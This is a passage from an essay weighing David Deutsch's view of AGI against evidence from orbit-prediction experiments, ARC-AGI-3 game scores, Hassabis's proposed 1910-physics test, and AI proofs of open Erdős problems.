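In the 2019 essay, Deutsch also predicts that the more someone forces a person's creativity into a single channel, the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. If he is right, the paper clip machine would be more incompetent than dangerous. One could test this by giving the same unfamiliar problems to two similar machines, only one of which could change its goals. His evidence is the long stasis of prehistoric societies, which may have had other causes. Until there is better evidence, a machine's fixed goal is a poor reason to deny that it creates explanations. A change of goals isn't good evidence of creativity either,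 unless the machine has a reason for it, because a programming error could also change its goals.

### Judging machines as we judge people

Turing thought behaviour was a fair basis for judging machines because it is how we judge each other. We can't observe other people's thoughts, but we politely assume that everyone thinks. A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026, by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, takes a similar approach and concludes that language models already have general intelligence. It defines general intelligence as requiring "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, 2026), and uses clear examples of general intelligence to determine what is sufficient. Breadth means ability in several fields, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and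 creative tasks. Depth means performing well in those fields, not just superficially. The commentary doesn't require perfection or superintelligence, because we don't require them of people.

Salvaggio objects that developers build language models to produce text that looks human, so it is circular to use the same tests to build and evaluate them. He thinks we should say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, not that it knows the law, because it may have reached the result by a process unlike a human's. He also thinks readers supply much of the knowledge they find in a model's output, just as someone with a superficial grasp of astrophysics can sound like an expert to a listener who knows none.

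The charge of circularity is strong when the evidence is fluent conversation, because developers trained the models to write as people do, and fluency shows only that the training worked. The charge is weaker when a model solves problems that weren't in its training and someone can check the answers regardless of how well they are written. Salvaggio partly accepts this for programming, where the code either runs or doesn't, and he says it is hard to distinguish a machine that codes from one that behaves as if it can. The charge is also weaker for the problem that Claude solved for Knuth, because Knuth had not found the solution himself and so can't have read it into the model's output.

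Deutsch disagrees with the commentary for a different reason. He could grant that a model is good at everything on the commentary's list and still deny that it is an AGI, because a system can be good at many existing tasks without creating a new explanation. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the summary of his Cambridge talk, states that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI". The commentary's standard is closer to how people usually use the word "intelligent", since we call a good doctor intelligent without asking whether she has discovered anything. But meeting that standard is no reason to think a system could discover something nobody knows.

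### Whether the criteria favour people

A machine could meet Deutsch's criteria, because his reply to Altman described evidence from a machine that would convince him. It is less clear whether he would accept any evidence that a human lacks the capacity to create explanations. He maintained in his interview with Patel that adults who fail basic literacy tasks could learn quantum computing. He also writes in the 2019 essay that people in static prehistoric societies had "in effect been reduced to AIs" by the time they grew up, with no aspiration except to avoid punishments and get rewards. These adults would fail the criteria he applies to machines, but he counts them as people because of their potential, and because they must have been creative as children to learn a language at all.

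He doesn't draw the same conclusion when a language model learns to write. He believes that a student who can explain the seasons has re-created the explanation, whereas a model that gives the same answer has presumably taken it from its training text. One relevant difference is that the model has read thousands of accounts of the seasons and the student perhaps one. But if the amount of text is what matters, we should be able to say how little a machine would have to read for its answer to count as its own.

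Deutsch has a better reason for crediting all people with the capacity to create explanations. Their brains have much the same design, so if some people create explanations, others probably can too, including those who never have. A follower of Deutsch would have to apply the same argument to machines. All copies of a language model are identical, so if one copy created a good explanation, the others would have the capacity too, however many times they had failed.

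### A machine with the physics of 1910

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that deals with much of the problem of authorship. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he suggests training an AI system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he says. The test uses Pfungst's method of removing the suspected source of the knowledge, in this case everything people wrote about the theory after Einstein published it.

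The choice of year determines how much the machine would have to discover:

| Last year of text | What the text contains | What the machine must find |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Newton's theory, its error about Mercury, and the mathematics of curved spaces | Special relativity, the link between gravity and acceleration, curved spacetime and its equations |
| 1910 | Also special relativity, Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime | Curved spacetime and its equations |
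| 1914 | Also an early version of the theory by Einstein and Marcel Grossmann, with the wrong equations for gravity | The right equations |

With the 1910 limit, the machine would have most of the ingredients of general relativity but would still need the idea that matter curves spacetime. If it succeeded, someone who thinks creativity is recombination could say the machine had recombined existing ideas, but would have to say the same of Einstein.

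Although the examiners know the right answer, Deutsch's objection to listing acceptable explanations in advance doesn't apply as long as that answer has no influence on the machine. But it could have an influence without anyone intending it. A modern footnote in a scanned book might mention curved space, or an examiner might ask whether gravity could be a kind of geometry. Developers might also train a thousand versions and keep the one that came closest to Einstein's theory. Their knowledge of the right answer would then have helped produce the machine's answer.

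A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1910 than developers now use, so the machine might reason poorly only because it had too little to learn from. Nearly all the physicists of 1910 also failed to find general relativity, and nobody concludes that they couldn't create explanations. A success would be far more informative, as it would be in Altman's example. Others have begun to train models on old texts, with more modest aims.

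Hassabis wouldn't rely on this test alone. Before considering a system a candidate for AGI, he would want to see several inventions, such as new physics, a conjecture that mathematicians find deeply meaningful, or a game as elegant as Go. He also wants thorough testing for gaps, because current systems can solve Olympiad problems and then make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone rewords a question slightly. These criteria combine the commentary's requirement of breadth with something close to Deutsch's requirement of new explanations, although Hassabis doesn't require that the machine be free to change its goals.

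Hassabis and Deutsch also agree that choosing problems is important. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science and says that current AI systems can't yet do it as well as human experts. His test would not measure this ability if the examiners asked the machine for a better theory of gravity. In a harder version, they would give it the physics of 1910 without asking about gravity, and see whether it found anything wrong with Newton's theory.

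## What AI systems have explained so far

To pass Hassabis's test, a machine must go beyond Newton's theory of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an easier test, in which a neural network had to find Newton's law from the motions of planets alone. The network predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly but did not apply the law when the researchers tested it on forces. Since then, AI systems have worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. Whether they explained anything depends on what they had to find for themselves and what people had given them.

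### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the position of every body at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had never seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that planets stay where they are. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

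Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Someone who knows this law needs very few measurements to work out the force at every point of an orbit. The researchers therefore gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and trained it to supply the rest. Its answers were poor.

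They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the network's answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple program that received the true masses, positions and speeds, and the search found Newton's law all five times.

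A light planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's mass, so the network may have been unable to learn the mass from the orbit. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the training data. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so anyone who knew the law could have calculated the other forces from either of these values and the distances.

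An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well without such a law. Researchers took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Their original training had rewarded them only for distinctions that affected the next move.

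Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force on the planet given at only ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The instructions didn't mention forces, so the models had to recognise for themselves that Newton's law of gravitation applied. All three can recite the law, but most of their results were poor. The trial was small, with five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

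### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started without information about which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which left its map of positions too distorted for calculating the inverse square of a distance. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

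Their network still didn't find Newton's law. It found something closer to Kepler's, that planets move in ellipses. But when the researchers let it see only the last two positions instead of the last hundred, they found the gravitational force in its internal activity. They measured how accurately they could read each quantity from that activity, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Positions the network could see | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
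|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |

Newton's theory explains why two positions have this effect. If **r**ₜ is the planet's position now and **r**ₜ₋₁ its position a short time Δ*t* ago, its next position is approximately

2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + **a**Δ*t*²,

where **a** is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms carry the planet straight on at the same speed, and the last one bends its path towards the sun. In the units that Liu and colleagues used, with Δ*t* = 0.2, the bend is 0.04 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 2. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to calculate the bend to predict well.

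This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but people supplied much of the physics. They gave the network two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form. The network did not output a law, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found the force only because they knew what to look for. The network that was given a hundred positions represented ellipses instead of forces, yet it predicted more accurately, so anyone judging by prediction alone would have chosen it.

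A learner may also fail because its data don't contain the answer. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) considers an object circling at a distance of 1. The object moves the same way whether the pull on it grows in proportion to distance or falls with the square of distance, so a learner couldn't tell the two apart however long it watched the circle. It could tell them apart by releasing the object somewhere else, because at a distance of 2 the first pull would be eight times the second.

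Later experiments with orbits haven't produced a network that arrives at Newton's law unaided. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network trained on simulated positions and speeds developed internal frequencies that match Kepler's third law, under which an orbit's frequency is proportional to its size to the power −3/2. The fitted power was −1.4991. The match is close, but Kepler's law describes a regularity that Newton later explained, and the researchers found the match by comparing the frequencies with a law they already knew.

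Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, improved a network's forecasts of orbits by also training it to output angular momentum, which stays constant as a planet orbits. The forecasts improved even though the network didn't use those outputs to make them. Again the physics came from people, who had calculated the correct angular momentum for every training example. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) reports that Newton's law can be recovered from a network built to represent bodies and the forces between pairs of them. The review treats the orbit experiment as a reminder that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence".

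The opposite mistake is to infer from bad output that a network has learned no law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) argues that a video model can learn a physical law and still produce videos that break it. The failure of Vafa's network is more informative than a bad video because the researchers gave the network examples of the quantity they wanted, and it still generalised incorrectly.

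### Unfamiliar games

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, has turned his ARC puzzles into simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released them as ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. A player has to act to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a system that wins by trying everything scores badly.

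The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the model that OpenAI began to release in September. These scores all come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a game to the model and passes back its moves:

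| Model | Date | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the launch | March 2026 | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

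ARC Prize now also reports results from a second harness with these features, called the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 96.7% on it even with its reasoning setting at "none", so remembering what has happened in a game seems to matter more than reasoning at length before each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

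Some harnesses contain people's knowledge of the games. The Decoder describes a handwritten one with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's writers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter gives a model a better memory but no hints about the rules. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the higher figure is better for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, as ARC Prize argued in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

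On the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games the systems won.

Astra's notes are better evidence than its score of whether it explained anything. On the standard harness, it invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, their positions, and the order in which to move them. In a separate trial, ARC Prize also let it write and run programs. In a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat, and then wrote a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared the predictions with what happened. This is close to conjecture and criticism, because Astra guessed what was there and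 how it behaved, and looked for errors in the guess.

An account of what the guards do is an explanation by Deutsch's definition if it makes sense of the observed moves, though a modest one. It has little reach, because the rules of one maze apply nowhere else. The designers also chose the games, gave them fixed rules and goals, and built them from basic ideas that people learn early in life. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and that it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. Astra has since had successors, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which was listed by late November in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of models by users' votes.

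### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are the best source of evidence that AI systems can find something new, because nobody knows the answers, but the problems must really be open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about.

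The results of 2026 are much stronger. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July, AI systems had independently made significant contributions to research mathematics. Its example is the unit distance problem, in which Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a flat surface.

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, mathematicians had made no progress on any of them for at least a decade. One proof concerns groups, which are collections of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had wondered for more than twenty years whether every group is sofic,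 and Astra proved that some are not.

OpenAI published these proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), if a proof passes, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten results had been peer-reviewed at the time of the announcement.

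People chose the problems, which seems to have been a larger contribution than it first appears. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, collects reports that other models could solve some of them once somebody asked. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable proved that non-sofic groups exist. By then the models, or the people asking, could have known the answer and that a proof was within reach. Even so, the models apparently had the ability to find such a proof before anyone asked them to.

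### A fixed set of problems

Announcements of successes don't show how often a system failed, so Epoch AI built a test from a fixed list of problems (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The list contains 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, and a system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, and every system had the same budget of $300 per problem (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

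The score is low, but the test was very hard. Bloom drew up the list after AI systems had already solved a number of Erdős's problems, so it contains only those that remained unsolved. Most professional mathematicians never solve a well-known problem of this kind. But the score does show that Astra cannot solve everything people ask it to.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems on the list already had solutions, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch counts every solution, whether or not AI was involved, so the total doesn't measure what machines have solved. It also notes that the training text of every model it had tested ended by June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems. These models therefore can't have learned a solution from their training text, which removes one of the main doubts about whether a model found a solution itself.

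### New ideas or known ones

Most mathematicians who have written about these results don't dismiss them as routine. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, as saying the new models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". Sahai finds beautiful new ideas in the work of AI systems, and Cohn concedes that a badly written AI proof may contain important ideas.

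Quanta also describes an earlier AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within a few days, related techniques had solved other important problems, so the idea had what Deutsch calls "reach".

Human mathematicians get a great deal of credit for putting known things together. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s using a link between elliptic curves and modular forms that other people had proposed decades earlier. A sceptic can say that the machine only combined a problem and a branch of mathematics that were both in its training text, but by that standard very little mathematics would count as a new idea.

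The sceptic makes a stronger point by distinguishing new proofs from new concepts. When Évariste Galois studied equations around 1830, he introduced the concept of a group, which changed the questions that mathematicians asked. The AI results described here answer questions that people had already stated precisely. A system that works only on such questions can prove theorems brilliantly without showing that it would notice when a new concept is needed.

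### Models trained on old texts

Outside mathematics, researchers can rule out borrowed answers by using Hassabis's method, which is to train a model only on old texts. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did something like this on a small scale in 2019. They trained a program on 3.3 million summaries of scientific papers, mostly about materials, to represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts got similar lists. The researchers then ranked materials by how similar the lists for their names were to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity.

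To test the rankings, the researchers trained versions of the program only on papers from before a certain year and compared the rankings with later research. Within the next five years, scientists studied the program's top 50 materials as thermoelectrics at about eight times the rate of random materials that nobody had yet tried. The program had therefore found information in the old papers that scientists had not yet acted on. It predicted which materials would be worth trying but did not explain why they would work. The researchers had also chosen the property to look for.

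Language models trained only on text from before an early cutoff date are newer. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have developed one called Ranke-4B, with versions trained on nothing written after 1913. They built it mainly to study how people of the time saw the world, for example what they expected before the First World War. The model has about four billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems, so a failure to come up with general relativity would be weak evidence about what a larger model could do. So far, training on old text has produced good predictions but no new theory.

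### Two readings of the record

People who treat intelligence as a quantity can point to how fast AI systems have improved. The best standard score on the ARC games rose from below 1% to 62.7% in under six months, while the same companies' models also advanced in mathematics. On this view, the orbit network was small and trained only on planets orbiting suns, so ellipses were all it needed. If it had also had to predict comets, tides and falling apples, one law of force might have worked better than a separate rule for each.

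That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the orbit experiments are still the hardest results for this side to account for. The network failed even though its predictions were already almost perfect. In Liu's version, the change that brought out the forces made the predictions worse. Maximizing the score would have led away from Newton's law, so increasing the measured quantity doesn't reliably produce explanations.

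Deutsch's followers can point out that people chose the problem in every case, and also set the test of success in the games and in Lean. No system described here replaced the question it was given with a better one. This reading fits the record well, but it makes the successes seem less surprising than almost everyone found them. In 2012 Deutsch held that the field had made no progress towards AGI, and his theory gave no reason to expect that a program without the capacity to explain would settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

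The proof that brought a new branch of mathematics to an old problem is probably the hardest result for Deutsch's followers to account for. The link between the two was not in the training text in any form that mathematicians had recognised, the proof checker contained no hint of it, and the link went on to help solve other problems. Astra's work on the maze poses a similar but smaller difficulty, because the system guessed at hidden rules, tested its guesses and added to them. If the capacity to explain has only one threshold, then either Astra has crossed it and is a person, or a machine can do these things without crossing it. Deutsch's followers will choose the second answer. They would then have to specify in advance which results a machine without the capacity to explain could never reach.
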